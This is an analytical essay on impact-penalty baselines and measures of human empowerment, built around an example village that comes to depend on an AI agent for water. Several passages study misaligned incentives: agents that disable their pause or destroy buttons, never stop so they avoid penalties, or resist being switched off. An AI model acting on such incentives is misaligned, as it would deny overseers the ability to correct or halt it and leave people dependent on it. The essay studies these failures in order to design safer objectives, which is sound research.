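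Rollouts still leave a gap, which the 2020 paper illustrates with a door. An agent has to go to a shop, so it must open the front door of the house. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline, the events run as follows:

1. The agent opens the door. In the rollout from this state it does nothing more, the door stays open and the vase breaks, so the agent pays for the vase now.
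2. It stands outside with the door open. If it does nothing, the vase breaks, so a broken vase is now the default.
3. It walks away. The vase breaks, as it does in the baseline, and the agent pays nothing further.

Closing the door would have saved the vase, but the agent has already incurred the penalty and would recover none of it. If the baseline is instead inaction from the start, the door is closed and the vase is intact. The agent would then keep incurring a penalty for a broken vase, so it has a reason to close the door. Closing the door is also offsetting, and in this case people want it.

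### A village that stops clearing its wells

People often lose alternatives in the way the vase is lost. Suppose an agent connects a village with a single well to a piped water supply that then runs by itself. The villagers stop clearing the well, and after 36 months it has silted up beyond repair. Without the piped supply, they would have kept clearing it. Each step is a month, the discount factor in the rollouts is 0.99, and reachability is undiscounted.

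| Baseline | Penalty on connecting the village | Each month while the well silts up | Each month after the well is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Inaction from the start | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.35 penalty is 0.99³⁶/2. The agent incurs it three years before the loss, and only if its model predicts that the villagers will stop clearing the well. Otherwise the agent is never penalized, because by the time the neglect is obvious, it is part of the default. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent incurs the penalty when the loss occurs, even if its model didn't predict it.

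The single penalty is also much smaller than a recurring one. If the agent discounts later penalties at the same rate, a penalty of 1/2 a month that starts 36 months after the agent connects the village and never ends adds up to about 35, discounted to the time of connection. That is 100 times the single penalty. The ratio is always 1/(1 − γ), so a designer could compensate by raising β, the weight on the penalty.

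A higher weight would not give the agent a reason to look after the well, though. Suppose clearing it reduces the agent's reward by 1 unit a month, and β is 50. With inaction from the start as the baseline, the agent would clear the well to avoid a penalty of 25 every month after its loss. With the stepwise baseline, it has already been penalized for the loss and gains nothing by clearing the well. It might even be penalized again for clearing it, because the well will now be lost in the baseline, and a measure that penalizes gains as well as losses can count saving it as a change. Krakovna said on AXRP that the stepwise baseline would penalize closing the door for this reason.

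Lindner and colleagues suggest that, after the action, the rollout might follow the agent's current policy instead of inaction. If the agent plans to keep clearing the well, this could reduce the penalty for connecting the village.

The timing changes if the agent has to keep pumping. In the early months, the villagers would go back to their well if the water stopped, so connecting them incurs no penalty. Suppose each month of neglect lowers the chance that they could still rescue the well by 1/36. The stepwise penalty is then 1/72 a month, which adds up to the full 1/2 after three years. With β at 50, this subtracts about 0.7 a month from the agent's reward. If the agent receives 1 a month for the water, it never has a reason to stop, and the village loses its well over the three years. With a baseline of inaction from the start, earlier neglect continues to count, so the penalty after m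 months is m/72. Multiplied by β, it exceeds the agent's monthly reward from the second month on.

### Krakovna's change of mind

In the 2019 revision of their first paper, Krakovna and colleagues put the stepwise baseline in the title. The baseline did well on Sushi, Vase and Box when combined with relative reachability or attainable utility. Undiscounted relative reachability with a baseline of inaction from the start did equally well, but it penalizes only irreversible changes. A year later, Krakovna and colleagues recommended inaction from the start because of the door example.

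They had to deal with bad offsetting some other way, so they used the task reward. If the agent earns a reward in every state where the vase is intact, it has no reason to break the vase afterwards. They argue that a designer cannot list everything an agent should leave alone, but ought to be able to say what the task is meant to achieve.

Filan doubted on AXRP that this would be feasible for ambitious tasks. People want a cure for cancer because of everything that patients will go on to do with their lives, and nobody could write all of that into a reward. Lindner and colleagues add three objections:

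- A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore the side effects of the states it is rewarded for.
- Many tasks have no clear state of completion.
- An agent that goes on earning after the task is done has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events bring about which others. The agent would leave alone whatever follows causally from reaching its goal and could undo its other effects. This works in the door example, because the broken vase is not a consequence of reaching the shop. It would fail in the village, where the goal is piped water and the villagers stop clearing their well because they have it. Their dependence is a consequence of the task's success, so the agent would leave it alone.

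Naiff and Goel propose a compromise in which the agent plans for a fixed period and compares the result with inaction over that period. The agent would then have a reason to clean up after itself in the short term and no reason to undo old changes. But the village loses its well after 36 months, so a comparison over a shorter period would leave out that loss.

Some later work still prefers the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) chooses it because it does not penalize the agent for inaction or penalize one action several times. Avoiding repeated penalties makes sense for a broken vase, which nobody can mend, but not for a neglected well, because repeated penalties give the agent a reason to keep the well open.

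By the time of the AXRP interview, Krakovna found all the existing baselines unsatisfying. She had considered restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent completes part of its task, but called this ad hoc, and she thought there might be no elegant answer.

### When doing nothing does harm

Under all the inaction baselines, doing nothing counts as harmless, or at least as no fault of the agent's. Krakovna and colleagues show how this can go wrong with the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point would cause a crash. The stepwise baseline therefore contains a wrecked car, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

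People who depend on an agent are in a similar position to the passengers. Suppose the village has lost its wells but still owns a drilling rig, which could give it a new well in a few months. If the agent stopped pumping, the villagers would have to leave within a week and sell the rig. Now the agent wrecks the rig. In the baseline rollout the village loses it anyway after n steps, so the penalty is only

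(1 − γⁿ)/2

With daily steps, a γ of 0.99 and n equal to 7, the penalty for wrecking the rig is about 0.03. It would have been 1/2 before the villagers came to depend on the agent. The penalty for destroying their last route to independence is smaller because they already depend on the agent, and it shrinks further the sooner they would suffer without the agent. This is partly because the rollouts that let the penalty register delayed effects also bring in the delayed harm of a withdrawal. In a comparison one day ahead, the baseline village would still have the rig.

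If the baseline were inaction from the start, the agent would incur the full penalty of 1/2, because in that world the villagers never gave up their wells. This baseline doesn't protect people who depended on the service before the agent arrived. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver, so that even inaction from the start ends in a crash. An agent that takes over the pumps of a city without wells would be in the same situation.

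A designer could choose a better default than inaction. For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road, but they say that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues mention policies that experts know to be safe, which take time to write and are not always feasible. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves the choice open in its formula:

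Rₜ(a) = Yₜ(a) − β · HR(Xₜ; a, a′)

Here Yₜ(a) is the outcome of action a, HR is its harm rate in the situation Xₜ, and a′ is the reference action, which the designer can specify in advance or take from a baseline policy.

For the village, the natural baseline is one in which the agent keeps the water running. The agent would then be penalized in full for wrecking the rig, because in the baseline the villagers stay and keep it. But the wells also silt up in that baseline, since the villagers have water and stop clearing them, so the agent would not be penalized for the neglect. This baseline therefore excuses the process by which the villagers become dependent, whereas a baseline in which the agent stops supplying water excuses damage to people who already depend on the agent. A designer could calculate both penalties and apply the larger, but this would restrict the agent more.

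*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* avoids the crash by comparing the agent's action with a "symbolic inaction" that leaves the world exactly as it is. This inaction exists only for the comparison, and the agent can't take it. In this baseline, the car stays where it is on the road and the villagers keep their water, so the agent would be penalized for the rig. But each comparison starts from the present state, so earlier losses no longer count. In a world that changes by itself, the agent would also be penalized for what other people do in each step, which is a small-scale version of the interference problem.

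Whoever chooses the default can choose one that makes an agent look harmless. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which prices the side effects of an agent's actions, has a contract fix the default in advance so that the operator cannot pick a convenient one after seeing the price. But a contract that names "do nothing" as the default fixes only the action. The consequences of doing nothing get worse as people come to rely on the agent, so the agent's measured effect shrinks.

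*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also uses a world without the agent, as a threshold for harm. The threshold is how well things would go, by human preferences, from the moment the agent becomes available if nobody deployed it. The paper calls performance below this threshold detrimental. Because the baseline never includes the agent, later dependence on it cannot lower the threshold. But the measure concerns how well things go, so the loss of the wells would count only if the expected future included a failure of the pump.

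*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests modeling that failure by assuming a chance at every step that the robot stops working, temporarily or permanently. This is meant to discourage policies that make people depend too much on the robot. The harm from its withdrawal is then counted among the predicted effects of the robot's own actions, instead of in the baseline, where it would excuse them.

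## Does measuring other people's options directly do better?

Measuring other people's options directly does better in the well example if the designer measures what people could do with the agent switched off. If the designer measures what they can do while the agent keeps working, losing all three wells doesn't change the result, because water still comes out of the tap. The main proposals differ in which of these they measure, and the difference is not always deliberate.

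### Rewarding the agent for what others can do next

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, who criticized earlier penalties for counting only the agent's own abilities, make other people's prospects part of the agent's reward. In their main setup, the agent does its task first and stops. Other people then use the same place, as students might use a shared kitchen one after another. They follow fixed policies, so the agent affects them only through the state it leaves behind. At the step that ends its task, the agent receives

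α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

Here r₁ is the ordinary task reward, s′ is the state the agent leaves behind, and F(s′) measures how good that state is for others. The weights α₁ and α₂ are called "caring coefficients". If α₂ is 0, the agent ignores everyone else.

F depends on value functions. V(s′) is the total reward that a person can expect from s′ onwards. The agent may not know which value function is correct, so the designer supplies several and gives each a probability P(V). They can belong to different people or represent different guesses about one person. There are three versions of F:

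| Version | F(s′) |
|---|---|
| Average | Σ P(V) · V(s′) |
| Worst case | The lowest V(s′) among value functions with P(V) above 0 |
| Decreases only | Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state |

The versions behave differently in a test where six agents enter a grid one at a time, each through a different door, and all want to play with the same doll. Under the average version, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst-case version, it leaves the doll where the longest walk to it is as short as possible. Under the decreases-only version, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for one of the six. An agent that considers only its own future abilities leaves the doll by its own door.

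The 2022 conference version also uses the simulated kitchen to compare the average version with a reward for the agent's own future abilities. Each cell below gives the extra steps for the first cook, then for the next.

| Scenario | No extra reward | Agent's own abilities | Next cook's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad (closing the fridge) | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut (allergy) | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
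| Salt (high shelf) | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies (preheating the oven) | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The first cook never took more than two extra steps when it considered the next cook. In the cookie test, the first cook had no use for the oven but turned it on anyway, which saved the next cook two steps. A pure side-effect penalty would not produce this kind of help. The decreases-only version is meant for designers who don't want such help.

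Another variant counts what people are able to start doing. In one example, five people need a key to collect parcels from a mail room, but some aren't allowed into every room where the agent could leave it. With α₂ set to 1, the agent leaves the key in the nearest room, which only two of the five can enter. At 5, it chooses a room that four can enter, and at 25 it walks to a common area open to all. This variant comes close to directly counting the people who still have an alternative.

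### The only key in Craft World

Craft World is a small grid inspired by the game Minecraft. To make a box, an agent needs wood, a hammer and a key to the factory, and there is only one key. Agents lose 1 point for each step. When the agents take turns, a first agent with α₂ at 0 leaves with the key, and the second can't make a box. A small positive α₂ makes the first agent return the key on its way out. At high values, it also carries materials to the factory for the second agent, and the average of the two rewards falls because the first agent loses more points by helping than the second saves.

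In their 2021 preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tested a version in which both agents are in the grid at once. At every step, the first agent receives its own reward plus α₂ times the reward it expects the other agent received in that step.

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
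| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. By returning the key, the first agent loses 1 point and saves the other agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ is above 1/90. By going second, the first agent loses 8 points and saves the other agent 8, so α₂ has to be above 1.

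The small weight needed to prevent such a large loss is encouraging. But the first agent never makes boxes for the second, so the second agent always loses the box when it loses the means to make one. A village with a water supplier is different, because people can lose the means to get water themselves and still have water.

### With the agent at work or switched off

In the constructed village, let a villager's value be 1 if she can get water and 0 if she can't.

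| Wells destroyed | Agent still supplying water | Agent held at no-op | Agent held at no-op, and each well out of order 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.999 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Two | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent supplies water, the villager's value never changes. If the agent is held at no-op, her value after the three losses is 1, 1 and then 0, so it drops when she becomes dependent. If wells sometimes fail, the losses reduce her value by 0.009, 0.09 and 0.9. Relative reachability assigns them penalties of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which ranks them in the opposite order.

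This changes the agent's incentives. Suppose again that each well's site is worth 15 to the agent, and that a useful job that requires breaking eggs is worth 20. With relative reachability, no penalty weight led the agent to do the job and leave the wells standing. If the designer puts a weight of 50 on the figures in the last column, the penalties for losing the three wells are 0.45, 4.5 and 45. The agent does the job, builds on two sites and spares the last well. With a weight of 200 it spares two wells, and with a weight above about 1,667 it spares all three. It still does the job at all these weights, as long as nobody's value depends on the eggs.

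When the agent and the others take turns, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' method measures people's options with the agent absent. V(s′) is calculated for a village where the agent has finished and nobody is pumping, so losing the last well reduces it. The researchers chose this order to simplify the problem and list it as a limitation, since people and machines rarely act in strict turns.

The simultaneous version loses this advantage. It adds up the rewards others receive while the agent works, and the villagers receive water every day, so the reward for considering them would fall only if the model predicted that the supply would stop.

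Even in the version with turns, the agent's help can continue after it finishes. If the agent leaves behind a pump that runs by itself, the villagers still have water, and V(s′) stays at 1 with no wells. The decreases-only version does not prevent this. It ignores improvements beyond the starting state, but a gain can still offset a loss within one value function. The preprint acknowledges that an agent might do harm and then just enough good to counterbalance it.

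The worst-case version could help here, because the designer can include a value function for a future in which the automatic pump fails. If the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000, that future has almost no weight in the average version but counts in full in the worst-case version. But if one villager is bedridden and can't fetch water from any source, the lowest value is 0 with or without wells, so the agent receives no penalty for destroying them.

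### A supplier that never finishes

The penalty for other people's losses applies only when the agent stops, so the agent may decide not to stop. Suppose the villagers' value is 0 with water and −1 without it, and α₂ is 50. An agent that has destroyed the wells would lose about 50 by stopping, but receives a reward of 1 for each day it carries on. It therefore carries on indefinitely and never incurs the penalty.

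Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues recognize this incentive and prove that it disappears if there is no discounting, some policy is certain to finish, and the agent's task reward is negative at every step. An agent that never finished would then run up an unlimited loss. The proof applies to a robot that loses a point for every step it takes, but not to a supplier that earns money every day.

A designer could instead calculate the villagers' prospects at every step as if the agent stopped at that moment. The future task reward already has a suitable form, and applying it to the villagers' values would add α₂ · (1 − γ) · F to the agent's reward at every step. With γ at 0.99 and α₂ at 50, destroying the last well would lower the agent's reward by 0.5 a day, or 50 in total after discounting, even if the agent never stopped.

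### A measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, go further and give the robot no task of its own. Its only aim is to increase people's power, which they define as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The calculation has four steps:

1. A goal g is a set of states that a person h might want. V_h(s, g) is the probability that h attains g from state s, given how h is likely to act and what the robot will do.
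2. These probabilities give X_h(s) = Σ V_h(s, g)^ζ, summed over h's possible goals. The person's power in bits is log₂ X_h(s).
3. The robot's reward in state s is U(s) = −(Σ X_h(s)^(−ξ))^η, summed over people.
4. The robot adds up U over time, with a discount for later steps, and favours actions that lead to higher totals. It does not always take the action that scores best, in case the measure has left something out.

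The exponent ζ is above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2, or one bit of power. A person with four possible goals, each attainable half the time, has an X of 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or zero bits. The robot is therefore averse to risk and prefers to give people a few reliable options over many uncertain ones.

The exponent ξ makes the robot averse to inequality. With ξ at 1, if two people each have four certain options, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. If one has eight options and the other two, the sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625. The robot tries to keep this sum low, so it prefers the equal split, although both cases add up to four bits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a later paper by Heitzig and Potham, works out how far this protects someone's last bit of power. With ξ at 1, taking that bit from one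 person outweighs any gain for one other person who also started with one bit. With ξ at 3, it outweighs any gains for seven such people. The exponent η, which is above 1, discourages the robot from letting people's power collapse at one time to raise it at another.

Heitzig and Potham tested the method in a grid where a locked door separated one human from part of the space. The robot did not know where the human wanted to go, but it could fetch a key. In all five training runs, it learned to get the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is good evidence that a robot can help without knowing a person's goal. The test provides little evidence about inequality, because there was only one human, or about dependence, because the door stayed open without further help from the robot.

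Whether the measure would register the loss of the wells depends on the list of goals. Suppose each villager has two possible goals for a given day, to have water or to go without. While the robot supplies anyone who opens a tap, each villager can achieve either goal and so has one bit of power, with or without wells. If the robot stopped supplying water after the wells were gone, each villager would have zero bits. The formula still gives one bit, because it calculates V under the robot's own policy, which is to keep supplying water.

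The loss does register if people might care about the wells themselves. Suppose the possible goals are the eight combinations of working and broken wells on some later date, and the villagers can block a well but nobody can repair one. Destroying the three wells one by one reduces the number of attainable goals from 8 to 4, then 2, then 1. For one villager, with ξ at 1 and η close to 1, these losses lower the measure by about 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Losing the last well now matters most, but so would losing the last of three vases, because nothing in the calculation refers to water.

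Gains can also cancel losses. If the robot replaces the wells with a pipe that villagers can adjust to 16 settings, X rises from 8 to 16. Each villager gains one bit of power despite losing every independent source of water. *A Fair Objective* warns of this kind of distortion when a list includes many more variations of some goals than of others. Relative reachability avoids the problem through truncation, which counts gains as zero so that they can't offset losses.

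One part of the 2025 method comes closer to what Emerson's theory requires. To predict how people will behave, it assumes they expect the robot to take the worst action it has not ruled out through a binding commitment. Villagers without wells would expect the robot to shut the tap, so they could count on no water. Heitzig and Potham use this assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, but they measure power under its actual policy. A measure based on the worst case would register the loss of the wells, and would also register padlocks to which the robot holds the key. But it might assign little value to working wells, since the worst action could be to smash them before anyone drew water.

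### Why the robot might protect itself instead of the wells

The measure does give some weight to life without the robot if the robot expects people to switch it off occasionally. *A Fair Objective* studies a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. A person has power y with the robot's help and x without it. The robot usually disables the destroy button, because destruction would make the loss of its help permanent. When x and y are large, it prefers a working pause button to disabling both buttons if approximately

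p · γ · (y − x) < 1

where p is the chance per step that the person pauses it. With p at 5% and γ at 0.99, the robot leaves the pause button working if the gap between y and x is less than about 20 bits.

Destroying people's alternatives lowers x without changing y, so it widens the gap. A robot that expects pauses can prevent the resulting loss of power either by preserving the alternatives or by making sure that nobody pauses it, and the formula does not favour preserving them.

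The assumed breakdown that Heitzig and Potham suggest as a remedy for dependence removes the second way out. The designer adds the breakdown to the robot's model of the world, so disabling a button does not make it less likely. They recommend a breakdown rate above 1 − γ per step. For one villager whose two goals are to have water or go without, with γ at 0.99 and ξ and η set to 1 for simplicity, the robot's expected total is −50 while the wells work, whether or not the robot breaks down. If the robot destroys the wells, the total is still −50 with no assumed breakdowns, but it falls to about −83 with a 2% chance per step of a permanent breakdown. With a chance of 1 in 10,000, it falls only to about −50.5, so a realistic rate for a reliable machine would protect the wells very little.

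They also suggest assuming a small chance that the robot becomes corrupted and works to reduce people's power. This would give it a reason to preserve alternatives that it could not later take away. The locked-door test included neither remedy.

The measure does not limit the robot's own power. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the robot opens boxes of switches, and each switch controls some part of the world. The robot hands over the switches whose labels people can read and keeps the rest, since sorting them out would delay the next box. If people can read two labels out of five, they gain two switches from that box and the robot gains three. By this measure the people are better off, but in Emerson's terms they may now depend on the robot for whatever the other three switches control.

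### Non-obstruction

Turner's idea of non-obstruction makes the agent's absence part of the test. It considers a range of goals that people might have. For each goal, it asks how well people would do with the AI switched on and how well they would do with it left off, assuming that they act as people with that goal would. The AI is non-obstructive if, for every goal G in the range,

V_G(on) ≥ V_G(off)

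The comparison includes people's responses, so an AI that starts badly can still pass if people notice the problem and correct it in time. Turner therefore connects the idea with correctability. A designer who is unsure what people want can protect many possible goals at once by making sure people can redirect the AI. An AI that does nothing also passes, so the test sets a minimum standard and does not measure usefulness.

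An agent that destroys every well passes this measure as long as it keeps supplying water on good terms. The villagers have water from the agent when it is on, and they would have had water from their wells if it were off, so the value is 1 in both cases.

Suppose the agent later demands so much in return that the villagers' value falls to 0.4. If "off" means that nobody ever switched the agent on, their value with it off is 1, so the agent fails the test. But if someone repeats the test after the wells have gone and takes "off" to mean switching the agent off now, their value with it off is 0, so the agent passes.

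To detect dependence, the designer can leave the agent out of both sides of the comparison:

loss = max(V_off(s′ₜ) − V_off(sₜ), 0)

Here sₜ is the current state, s′ₜ is the baseline state, and V_off is how well a person would do from a given state if the agent took the no-op from then on. In the village, if the baseline is inaction from the start, the loss is 0 after the first two wells and 1 after the third, whatever the agent supplies or charges. The decreases-only version of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' method amounts to this formula when the agent has finished and the baseline is the starting state.

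### Helping one person at another's expense

Anyone measuring people's options has to choose whose options count. In small grid worlds with more than one person, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase one person's empowerment. The assistant sometimes left the other person with less influence over the environment and able to earn less reward. Training it to increase both people's empowerment reduced the problem, but the person it had been assisting then earned less.

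Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues built a case in which consideration for one agent harms another. Three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden belonging to one of them, who loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. If the first agent cares a little about the owner, it walks around the garden. If it puts ten times as much weight on the owner as on itself, it spends 50 points on a fence, which also keeps out the third agent and forces it to take the longer path. Similarly, an agent that cared mainly about one farmer might fence off the village's last well to protect the farmer's crops.

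An aversion to inequality makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, suppose the robot can divide one unit of a resource between two people. If each person's power in bits equals the amount received, an equal split is best. If power equals the square of the amount, the robot gives everything to one person, because with ξ and η set to 1, the sum it minimizes is 1.5 when one person receives everything and about 1.68 when they share equally. Many alternatives behave like this second case because they require a whole item, such as a drilling rig, and half of one is useless.

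The person who receives the rig may gain power over the neighbours by controlling their water. *A Fair Objective* leaves for later research people's ability to influence one another's power. This is a serious omission for a question about dependence, because an agent could avoid making people dependent on itself and still make most of them dependent on one person.

### What the designer would have to know

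All these methods need a model of what people want and what they can do. In the considerate-agent experiments, the researchers specified the other agents' rewards or let those agents learn in the same small grid. For real settings, they suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but don't try to build a realistic set of value functions. Heitzig and Potham hope to get a general list of possible human goals from language models, which would remove the need to collect data on each person.

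Measuring how much people want something makes it harder to compare one person with another. Value functions can give water more weight than a choice of radio station, as Emerson's account of dependence requires, but the designer then has to put everyone's values on a common scale. If a brewery's rewards run into the thousands and a villager's run from 0 to 1, an average will favour the brewery. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by using probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1. But their basic formula counts every goal equally, so losing water can count the same as losing a radio station. A designer could weight the goals, but would then again have to judge how important each one is.

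Predicting how people would behave without the agent is harder still. Suppose the model learns the villagers' habits while the agent is supplying water, including that they walk to the tap when they want water. If it keeps that policy fixed and removes the agent, the villagers walk to a dry tap. Their value is then 0 even with three working wells, so destroying the wells doesn't lower it. A model that assumes the villagers would do whatever worked best may instead overestimate their options, for example by assuming they would dig a new well when they don't know how. Klassen and colleagues' kitchen tests showed that whether people know where to look also matters.

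The designer also has to decide how long the agent's absence lasts and what it includes. If the village has a tank that holds a week's water, a one-day shutdown won't show the dependence that a one-month shutdown would. If the agent's owner also owns the pipes, a model that switches off the software but leaves the pipes running misses most of what the owner could withdraw. Modeling the loss of one agent also misses too much if the nearest alternative is another agent from the same company, because one dispute or fault could stop both. A trial shutdown while the wells still worked would answer some of these questions, but once the wells were gone it would leave the village without water.
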